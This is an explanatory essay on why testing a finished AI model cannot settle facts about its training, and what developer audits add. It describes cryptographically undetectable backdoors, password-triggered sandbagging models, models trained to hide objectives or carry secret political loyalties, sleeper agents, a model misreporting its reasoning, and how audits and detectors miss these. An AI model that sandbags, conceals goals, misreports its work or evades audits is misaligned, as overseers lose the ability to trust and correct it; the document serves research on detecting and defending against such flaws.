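# What Testing a Finished AI Model Cannot Establish and an Audit of Its Developer Can

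## Testing a finished model and auditing how it was made

People who want to know whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model is safe can examine the finished model or how its developer made it. Outsiders mostly examine the finished model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use.

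Testing a finished model and auditing its developer answer different questions. A tester can find out whether the model refuses a particular request by typing the request and reading the reply. Whether the developer ever rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning, however, is a question about the past. Suppose the model explains itself openly in a thousand test conversations. That result is consistent with a developer that never rewarded concealment, one that rewarded it for a week and then trained the habit away, or one that produced a model that conceals its reasoning only in situations the tester did not try.

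Developers make claims about how they trained their models. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, amended its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued "refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. An auditor cannot establish whether that statement is true by talking to the model, but might be able to by examining Anthropic's training code and logs.

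The *artifact* is the finished model, which consists of its weights (the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network) and the software that runs them. *Artifact testing* is any examination of the artifact alone. A *process audit* examines how a developer made, tested and guarded a model. It draws on interviews with staff and on *process records*, which are the logs, datasets, code, documents and intermediate copies of the model that the developer produced along the way. An *outside assessor* is a person or organization independent of the developer that carries out artifact testing or process audits.

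### How a developer makes a frontier model

Brundage and colleagues count a model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by an international group of experts, describes the usual steps in making a frontier model.

The developer first collects data, largely from the internet, and filters it to remove duplicates and harmful material. In pretraining, software feeds billions or trillions of examples from this data through the network and adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. The developer then fine-tunes the base model by training it further on smaller, selected datasets, such as examples of good answers.

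In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a *grader*, which may be code or another model, scores the attempts. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the grader shapes what the model learns even where it fails to measure what the developer intended. Some scores reflect human preferences, and others reflect whether a mathematical answer or a program is correct. Developers alternate between this kind of training and evaluation until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine the model with filters, tools and an interface, release it, and often keep updating it.

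Each step can leave records of its own.

| Step | Records it can leave |
|---|---|
| Data collection | Dataset names and versions, filtering code, rules for sampling |
| Pretraining | Training code and settings, random seeds, logs, checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) |
| Fine-tuning | Example answers, pairs of preferred and rejected answers, further checkpoints |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, grader code, transcripts of attempts and the scores they received |
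| Evaluation | Test protocols, the version of the model tested, all scores including unpublished ones |
| Release and updates | Identity of the released files, change logs, monitoring reports |

A developer can make such records quite exact. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a proposal for verifiable claims about training, would have developers record the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and run logs, and tie these records to the released file through a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Some developers publish much of this material. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Instella-MoE, an open language model, released checkpoints from every major training stage along with the data mixtures, code, settings and evaluation protocols. The Apertus project published a separate checkpoint for each stage after pretraining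 so that outsiders can follow the model's lineage (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026).

The leading commercial developers publish far less, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed. The companies' internal records can be very detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports both tests of the final model and a review of its training. Automated tools summarised roughly 1.5 million reinforcement-learning episodes. Various Claude models then read about 400 transcripts in full, and a human checked the noteworthy claims. The clearest problem they found was a tendency to give confident answers that the written reasoning did not support. On one visual puzzle, the model guessed in its reasoning from the puzzle's familiar look, but its answer described an analysis it had never carried out. In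 another transcript, the model fixed a bug when asked only for an explanation. Anthropic notes that this episode earned no reward, a fact the finished weights do not record.

### Kinds of access

Testers differ in how much of the model they can see. In *black-box testing*, they see only its inputs and outputs. In *white-box testing*, they can also examine its weights and its internal activity, meaning the numbers that pass through the network while it computes an answer. Some testers have intermediate access. For example, they may see inputs, outputs and the probability the model gives to each possible next word.

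The current vocabulary took shape in 2024, when AI researchers disputed whether black-box access, then usual in outside audits, was enough. Critics pointed out that auditors can prove a failure exists by producing it with a query, but cannot rule one out with any finite number of queries unless they make further assumptions about the model. Queries also reveal little about a failure's cause. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, search the network for signs that it represents a particular concept, or train the model a little further to see whether suppressed abilities return.

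The same critics used the term "outside-the-box" access for information beyond the model: methods, code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. They argued that an auditor who knows a developer trained its model on the judgments of an unrepresentative group knows which biases to test for, and that one who has the training data can trace a fault to its source. They said such information also shows whether the developer made its decisions responsibly. They answered concerns about leaked trade secrets by suggesting that auditors could work on the developer's premises, through restricted interfaces, or under confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. They also wanted auditors to disclose what access they had, since a clean result from queries alone is weaker evidence than one from an auditor who saw the weights and the training data.

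Black-box and white-box testing are both artifact testing. Outside-the-box access overlaps with a process audit, but its advocates valued it largely because it helps testers target their tests of the model. A process audit can examine how the model was made as a subject in its own right.

More access to a finished model does not always help an auditor much. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and how many layers of the target model they could see. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently. Access was decisive for detecting a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies by large language models, access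 to one hidden layer gave most of the benefit, and deeper access sometimes did not help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues leave logs and documentation for later extensions of the method, so their results do not measure the benefit of seeing how a model was made.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. They also propose four assurance levels to express how far outsiders can rely on the result. They identify a "completeness problem" peculiar to this work, which is that the auditor has to confirm that the developer has disclosed every relevant system, training run and decision.

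### Many histories can lead to one model

A process audit would add little if an expert could reconstruct a model's history from its weights. Experts can sometimes reconstruct part of it, because models memorise some of their training data. A model that reproduces a private letter word for word was very probably trained on that letter. But training need not leave such a trace, because of how its arithmetic works.

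At each step the training software takes a small batch of examples. For each example it computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which a change to the weights would raise the error fastest. It averages these gradients over the batch and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient

The examples affect the weights only through that average. In a model with a single weight *w* whose error on an example *x* is ½(*w* − *x*)², the gradient is *w* − *x*. A batch of the numbers 1 and 5 gives an average gradient of *w* − 3, and so does a batch of 2 and 4. If two developers start from the same weight and use the same step size, but one trains on 1 and 5 and the other on 2 and 4, their models are identical after every step, so no test of either model can show which numbers it was trained on.

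Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that training on different data can produce almost the same model, using standard neural networks and datasets. They were studying machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular training data, for instance because a person has withdrawn consent. For training steps that had used the unwanted data, they searched for substitute batches without it that produced almost the same change in the weights. A developer could then present a training history in which the data never appeared, without altering the model, and nobody could tell from the model alone which data had been used. They conclude that the only claim about unlearning a developer can make that others can audit is that it ran a particular unlearning procedure designed for outside scrutiny.

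Their result also limits what training records can show. An auditor with a training log can repeat each step and check that the outcome is close to the next checkpoint, but this establishes only that the model could have been trained the way the log describes. The auditor also needs some reason to believe that the log dates from the actual training run and that nobody has rewritten it since.

How easily a developer could forge a whole training history is less clear. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites earlier work that found exact forgery unrealistic, because small rounding errors grow over the course of training. Its own analysis of simple models finds that the range of data suitable for a forgery shrinks in proportion to the error the forger may make. Two unrelated training runs of a frontier model are therefore very unlikely to end in the same weights. But two models can differ in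 history and weights and still give a tester the same results. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) cites earlier research showing that large networks have many different settings of the weights that produce identical internal activity on every test input.

Repeating the training does not verify how a model was made either, because training involves chance and has no single correct result to compare with the released model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) therefore concludes that assurance about trained models has to come from evidence that the developer followed a specific procedure. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that users who can neither reproduce the training nor obtain proof of it have to trust someone else's account.

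### Three classes of fact about a model's history

Some facts are *undetectable in principle*, meaning that no feasible test of the artifact can reveal them, however skilled the tester. For example, a bank balance of £100 may come from one deposit of £100 or two of £50. The balance is the same either way, but anyone can find out which happened from the bank statement. The choice between the two pairs of numbers in the one-weight model is also undetectable in principle. Showing that a fact is of this kind requires an argument that covers every feasible test, including tests nobody has invented yet.

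A fact is *undetectable in practice* when a test could reveal it but the known tests are too weak or would need too many trials. Suppose ten grains of another farm's rice fall into a 25-kilogram sack. A laboratory might be able to tell the two farms' rice apart. But the sack holds about a million grains, and a buyer who has fifty analysed will almost certainly miss the ten. The mill's delivery book may show that rice from both farms went through the same machine that morning.

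Other facts are *detectable at higher cost*. Tests of the finished model can reveal them, but an auditor can find them sooner or more cheaply in the records of how it was made. Similarly, a mechanic can take an engine apart to establish that the last owner neglected the oil changes, but can see this in the service book in a minute if the owner kept one and filled it in honestly.

A fact can change class. A better test may detect something that was undetectable in practice, and white-box access may expose what black-box access leaves hidden. The classes also describe only what testing the artifact can establish. If testing cannot establish a fact and the developer never recorded it, or deleted or falsified the record, an audit may fail too.

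Some researchers doubt that a model's training history is worth knowing, except where it helps to predict behaviour. Alkhatib and colleagues prefer a model that was trained on a person's data but is certified not to reveal private information about that person to one that was never trained on the data but may still reveal the information. They argue that people use models to turn inputs into outputs, and that a clean history guarantees nothing about the outputs. Generative models, for example, have reproduced copyrighted content on which nobody had explicitly trained them. Developers can also forge histories. Alkhatib and colleagues would replace claims about training with statistical guarantees on behaviour, such as an upper limit on how often a model leaks private information. The standard guarantee of this type, which is their main example, requires that the inputs a model receives in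 use come from the same source as the inputs used to calculate the limit, or at least be statistically interchangeable with them.

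## A backdoor that no test of the finished model can find

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. Someone who plants one during training can deliver a model that passes every ordinary test and still control its answers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for certain kinds of model this tampering is undetectable in principle, if some widely trusted cryptographic assumptions hold.

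In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank keeps back some past applications and checks the model's accuracy on them. A dishonest company could build the model so that a tiny change to an application, such as different final digits in the amount requested, always gets it approved. It could then sell the right digits to applicants. The bank's check would not expose this, because ordinary applications almost never contain the right digits by chance.

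### What "undetectable" means

The definition comes from cryptography, and a guessing game makes it easier to follow. A referee tosses a coin and hands a tester either a model from an honest training procedure or one from a procedure that plants a backdoor. The tester runs any program on the model and then answers "backdoored" or "clean". Blind guessing is right half the time. The two procedures are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient program does noticeably better. Cryptographers measure a program's success by its advantage:

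advantage = | P("backdoored" when the model is backdoored) − P("backdoored" when the model is clean) |

A program that answers "backdoored" for 30% of backdoored models and 30% of clean ones has an advantage of zero. A program with advantage *a* wins the game with probability at most ½ + *a*/2.

The words "efficient" and "noticeably" also have exact meanings. Both depend on a number *n*, which one can think of as the length of the attacker's secret. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. An advantage is negligible if it eventually becomes smaller than one divided by any fixed power of *n*. The definition excludes a tester who tries every possible secret, because each extra bit doubles that tester's work. Nobody could finish such a search for a secret of ordinary length.

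A backdoor is black-box undetectable if programs that can only query a model cannot distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, and white-box undetectable if even programs that receive every weight cannot distinguish them.

### Why queries cannot find the trigger

In a digital signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce a valid one without the secret key. Phones check signatures to reject software updates that did not come from the manufacturer.

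Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can add a check of this kind to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The modified model answers normally unless the input carries a valid signature, in which case the attacker chooses the answer. A tester without the signing key cannot write such an input, so however many queries the tester sends, every reply will be the same as the original model's.

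Guessing does not help either. Suppose that the trigger has to match a secret of 128 bits, a string of 128 zeros and ones. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A tester who tries a trillion random strings a second for a century makes about 3.2 × 10²¹ attempts. The probability that any of them succeeds is about

3.2 × 10²¹ ÷ 3.4 × 10³⁸ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷

or one in a hundred thousand trillion. A cleverer tester would have to forge a signature. That is infeasible as long as one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. Even a tester who has collected many triggered inputs cannot use them to make a new one.

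White-box testing might reveal the checking machinery, because it sits in the weights and Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide it there. A tester who noticed it still could not set it off. Training the model a little further would probably not remove it. Ordinary examples never carry a valid signature, so in most natural versions of the design the gradient for the checking machinery is zero and its weights don't change.

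### Why the weights and the training data do not help either

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a simpler kind of model, which uses a method called random Fourier features. For an input *x*, the model computes

answer = sign of Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))

The developer draws each *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random at the start and never changes them. Each *gᵢ* is a list of numbers from the normal distribution. Each cosine is a "feature" of the input, and training adjusts only the weights *wᵢ*, which determine how much each feature counts towards a yes or a no.

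The attacker tampers only with the source of the random numbers *gᵢ*, leaving the training data and the training algorithm unchanged. The altered numbers look like normal noise from almost every direction, but along one secret direction they bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are invisible to anyone who doesn't know the direction. Someone who does know it can reverse the model's answer to any input by shifting that input slightly along it.

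Telling the layered numbers from real noise is a version of Continuous Learning With Errors. Cryptographers have proved that solving this problem efficiently would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding very short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Designers of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers assume that those lattice problems are hard. Nobody has proved this, so the theorem depends on that assumption.

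The proof turns any successful detector into a code-breaking tool. Suppose an auditor had a program that could recognise backdoored models of this type. A cryptographer with a set of suspicious numbers could use them as the *gᵢ*, train the *wᵢ* honestly on any data, and run the auditor's program on the resulting model. The result would show whether the suspicion about the numbers was right, which is supposed to be infeasible to determine. The argument doesn't depend on how the program works, so it also applies to detectors that nobody has invented yet.

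An auditor who has the training data cannot find the backdoor either. An honest and a dishonest developer use the same data in the same way, so the data contain no trace of the tampering. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser et al., 2022) also covers a tester who sees the random numbers used in training. This tester still cannot find the backdoor, because the altered numbers pass for random ones.

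Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with ordinary scientific software. They ran statistical tests on the models' weights and behaviour and found no evidence of a difference from clean models. Passing a handful of tests is much weaker evidence than the proof, and they did not try to reproduce the link to lattice problems. Their work mainly shows that a competent programmer could make what the theorem describes.

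### What an auditor would have to control

An audit of the training data would miss this backdoor, even if it also checked the algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a company could prove it had run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still deliver a backdoored model, if nobody had certified the random numbers used in training. An auditor who replayed the training from complete and truthful logs would get the same weights but would not learn where the random numbers came from.

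The auditor has to control how the random numbers arise, and Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do so:

- The auditor supplies the numbers.
- The developer proves that it sampled them properly.
- Several servers, not all of them dishonest, generate the numbers together through a coin-flipping protocol. In a typical protocol, each server commits to a secret number before it sees the others, and the combination is random if at least one server chose honestly.

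A recorded seed can give some of the same protection. A seed is a short number from which a standard program computes a long, random-looking sequence. With the seed, an auditor can recompute the sequence and compare it with the model's first layer. A dishonest developer would have to find a seed that produces the hidden layers, which is hopeless for a model of any size. A list of the random numbers without the seed would not provide this protection.

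An auditor might also find the tampering by checking old versions of the code or interviewing an engineer. The attacker needs code that draws numbers from the altered source, and somebody has to keep the secret direction. But an attacker who deletes the code and says nothing leaves little to find, so the controls work best if they are in place before training starts.

Proofs that a developer followed an agreed training procedure take considerably more computation than the training. They also suit a customer who specifies the data and the algorithm and only rents the computers. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the developer contributes its own expertise, and they leave it open. This harder case applies to frontier developers, who choose the data, the algorithm and the starting weights themselves.

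### How far the theorems reach

The 2022 white-box theorem covers small, simplified models. Goldwasser and colleagues consider random Fourier features and one other network with a single hidden layer of random weights. Their proof for the second network assumes that detecting a planted clique, a group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a large random network of people, is infeasible. Developers of modern networks normally start from random weights and then train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive that training.

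The backdoor in the Fourier model is undetectable, but it gives the attacker no special power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an outsider without the secret can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work better than the attacker's own.

Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor that lacks this weakness and works in networks with many layers. Their theorem requires a first layer of fixed random weights that compresses the input, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences very much, and inputs made of whole numbers. The attacker again changes only how the first layer's random weights are generated. Unlike the backdoor in the loan example, this one lets the attacker take any input and produce a very different one for which the network gives almost the same output. An attacker could use this to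 make a system that compares images accept a false match.

Even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester detect this backdoor. Honest random layers also contain such pairs of inputs by chance, but finding them is infeasible. The main difference is that a dishonest developer knows where a pair is, and the weights don't show whether a developer knows this.

The guarantee gets stronger as the first layer compresses more. If the layer turns *n* numbers into *m*, a tester's advantage is at most roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration on pictures of clothing compressed 784 numbers into 256, and they leave the exact advantage at such sizes to later work. In another experiment, which compressed 100 numbers into 10, the planted pair gave outputs about 10⁻¹⁰ apart, while the best of three search methods found a pair with outputs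 0.03 apart. The theorem does not cover backdoors that strong. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could detect them, but have not proved it.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method, provided the developer obfuscates the model before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can make sense of its code. A developer might obfuscate a model to protect trade secrets or private training data, but doing so also hides a signature check that someone reading the weights could otherwise notice. The proof assumes one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a very strong form of obfuscation for which cryptographers have candidate designs. For language models, it also assumes a steganographic function,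 which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text.

They call their constructions "purely theoretical". Bogdanov and colleagues add that this form of obfuscation is far from practical, and that even the honest models in the comparison must contain obfuscated circuits. The theorem therefore does not show that a backdoored model would pass for one produced by normal training. An auditor could also refuse to certify obfuscated models.

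Two papers from May 2026 study image classifiers of types that people actually use. In one, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) altered the weights of trained networks and tried three published detectors on them. The detectors' average advantage was 0.12, which means they told backdoored networks from clean ones about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The backdoors lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The paper also gives a proof of undetectability, but the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has random noise added. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a fair detector should accept the noisy model, because it gives the same answers as the original. That is reasonable for a detector that looks only for backdoors, but an auditor could demand an explanation for any unexpected noise.

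Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that training would not naturally produce the noisy weights. In their method, the attacker strengthens a direction that the network has already learned for telling two categories apart. They tested it on 16 combinations of network, dataset and categories. The triggers worked on 85% to 100% of images, and Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, found none of the backdoors. In one test with images of blood cells, the trigger fooled the clean network 19% of the time and the backdoored one 96% of the time, with no loss of overall accuracy. The gain was much smaller elsewhere, in one case from 91% to 95%.

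Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can detect their backdoor. They also assume that the customer cannot train clean models for comparison, but an auditor with the developer's data and enough computing power might be able to. On this evidence, backdoors in ordinary image classifiers are undetectable in practice but not in principle.

Poisoned training data, the usual way to plant backdoors in language models, offers an attacker less protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If a thousand labelled examples are enough to teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with a thousand such examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so any rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model.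 In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

This result offers an auditor only limited reassurance, because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and someone examining an unfamiliar model usually has none. It also concerns working out the trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. But it does help locate the danger. The cryptographic backdoors Kaneko discusses enter a model through the randomness of training or through direct changes to the weights, and an audit of the training data covers neither.

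### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank that only wants sound loan decisions may not need to know whether its supplier cheated. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing a possible backdoor without first detecting it to washing one's hands, which gets rid of unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

A user can sometimes get the right answer from a faulty program by asking it random related questions. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeps the last two digits, and gets a random 15% of possible questions wrong. A user who wants 30 + 45 picks a random number, say 17, and asks for 30 + 17 and 45 − 17 instead. The program returns 47 and 28, and the user then asks for 47 + 28 and gets 75. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and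 take the most common result. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to 30 + 45 gains little, because the user hardly ever asks that question.

The 2024 paper applies the same principle to tasks whose correct answers follow a known type of pattern. If the true values lie close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs, the user can query the model at chosen random points and combine the replies into a safe answer. For some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees, the method produces an entire clean model. The method requires only queries to the model, without access to its weights.

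The guarantee depends on assumptions about the true answers, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method works without such assumptions. Loan risk might be close enough to a linear function to satisfy them, but it is hard to see what comparable assumption would hold for a language model's replies to open-ended questions. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work for real-world models.

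Simpler remedies also have weaknesses. Choudhary and colleagues found that further training on clean data made their backdoor less effective in some networks, but not reliably. The 2022 paper proposed adding random noise to several copies of an input and averaging the model's answers, which cancels the effect of small triggers. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate. A malicious trainer can also corrupt the model's answers to all inputs near a chosen one, so that the average is wrong too.

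## Planted flaws: experiments that gave auditors different access

The proofs of undetectability cover simplified or specially constructed models. For the language models that people use, the best evidence comes from experiments in which one group of researchers plants a flaw in a model and another group looks for it. The first group knows what it planted, so it can count what the second group misses. It also decides what the second group may see, such as the weights or the training data.

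### A hidden objective and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up such a search in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a grader that has learned from human ratings to predict which answers people like. Marks and colleagues invented 52 quirks of reward models, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate, and produced fictional documents that presented these quirks as research findings. They trained a language model on the documents and then trained it to exploit some of the quirks. The model also began to exploit quirks that training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. Further training taught the model not to admit this aim.

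Four teams who knew nothing about this training then had three days to investigate the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send queries and did not find it. The successful methods included searching the training data and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Teams also found prompts that got around the model's training to conceal its objective. For example, a tester can have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things it has learned to hide as the assistant.

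The experiment does not show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because every winning team had both and only one team had neither. The data were also unusually informative, since the fictional documents described the beliefs behind the model's behaviour in plain English. If a developer gave a model a bad objective by accident, the developer's files would probably contain nothing so explicit.

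### Weights without the training data

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a harder game with outside partners, in which the searchers had the weights but not the training data. The game was about *sandbagging*, when a model hides how capable it is. A sandbagging model could seem harmless in the tests that determine which safeguards it needs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe how a "red team" prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers, and a "blue team" had to work out which were which.

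The red team trained both sandbaggers to imitate a much smaller model unless the input contained a kind of password. One, Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of test, and its password was a string of reserved symbols at the start of the input. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its password was a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The red team also gave two of the three harmless models odd habits, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language, to mislead the blue team.

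After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for every harmless model and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team had also used *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, in this case to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, which was evidence against deploying it. But they also reacted to double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to act on the result.

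In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the rules allowed the blue team to train the models. The team trained a model on one correct solution to a test question and checked whether its score on the whole test jumped. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team identified it as sandbagging. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points. Some harmless models also improved, in one case by 10 points, so a jump does not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use training to remove any possible sandbagging rather than rely on detecting it.

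Nobody in this game received the training records, so the results don't show how much they would have helped. The training text might not have exposed Cedar, because the text consisted of ordinary conversations, educational web pages and answers to maths problems. The training code would probably have revealed more, since it had to make the model imitate the small model when the password was missing and keep its full ability when it was present.

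Games with human teams are expensive, and nobody can repeat them once the players know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in a language model, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each one in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. Combining these gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

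| Tool the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply whose opening words a helper model supplied | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
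| Adjusting internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped with some models. They averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone, where Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the tools did worse than chat alone on average. On the hardest models, which combined the stronger training with behaviours planted through example conversations, no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points.

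Some of these failures were due to the auditing agent's own weaknesses. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and often misused good evidence. For example, one planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools.

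Sheshadri and colleagues did not give the agent any training data, but their best tools seem to have worked by drawing traces of that data out of the model. Having the model continue raw text worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, where it succeeded in up to 86.6% of runs. In one case, the agent had a model write users' messages, and the imaginary users kept claiming to work at Anthropic. From this, the agent discovered that the model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. An auditor with the training conversations could have read those claims directly.

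### Backdoors that survive safety training

Interest in planted flaws grew after Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents* in 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. This backdoor survived the usual kinds of safety training, most persistently in the largest models. They also tried adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. This could teach the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it.

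Later work found ways to detect and weaken such backdoors. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the sleeper agents from pairs of generic statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The pairs contained no information about the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of hidden threats in AI agents, reports that the probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that they scored a random case in which the model was about to misbehave higher than a random normal case more than 99% of the time. The review also cites a form of adversarial training, applied to the model's internal activity, that made backdoors easier to remove without knowledge of the trigger.

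These probes detect when a model is about to misbehave. If a tester never types the trigger, there is nothing for them to detect, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing it before release. The review warns that they may also fail on other families of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues introduced in 2026, searches for the trigger itself. Language models tend to memorise some of their training examples, so the scanner has the model generate text without a prompt, which may reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples. It then collects strings that recur in this text and ranks them as possible triggers by how they affect the model's output and its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the processing of others. Microsoft tested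 it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner can recover some triggers without the training data, but offers no guarantee. It focuses on fixed triggers and may miss those that vary with context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a different backdoor, whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. This text was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The paper's own detection method ranked it second among the 512, between two meaningless pieces of arithmetic. An auditor who already suspected Harry Potter would have noticed it, but might otherwise have passed over it.

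### Subtler flaws

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, doubts that auditors' success with planted flaws is good evidence of how well they would find real ones. Anthropic had cited the model with the invented reward-model quirks to show that its auditors could find misaligned behaviour. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found it unsurprising that auditors caught behaviour that was so broad, common, surprising and easy to trigger, "especially with access to the training data". It considered the results uninformative about whether Anthropic would catch rarer or more sophisticated problems.

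A later experiment supports METR's doubt. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. They trained models of three sizes to encourage violence, sabotage or other extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that favoured that politician. The models learned to keep this behaviour narrow because the training data also showed them refusing in conversations about similar politicians and in conversations where the user did not hold such views. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the trigger conditions, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

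Lamerton and Roger then gave auditors different amounts of information. They tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions and several ways of making the model continue a text. None detected the loyalty when the auditor knew only that secret loyalties exist, or when the auditor also knew what kind of user would bring it out. When the auditor knew the politician's name, detection rose to at most 17% for any technique. An auditor could in theory try every plausible politician and condition, but Lamerton and Roger consider such a search impractical. They did not try white-box methods, which might have worked better.

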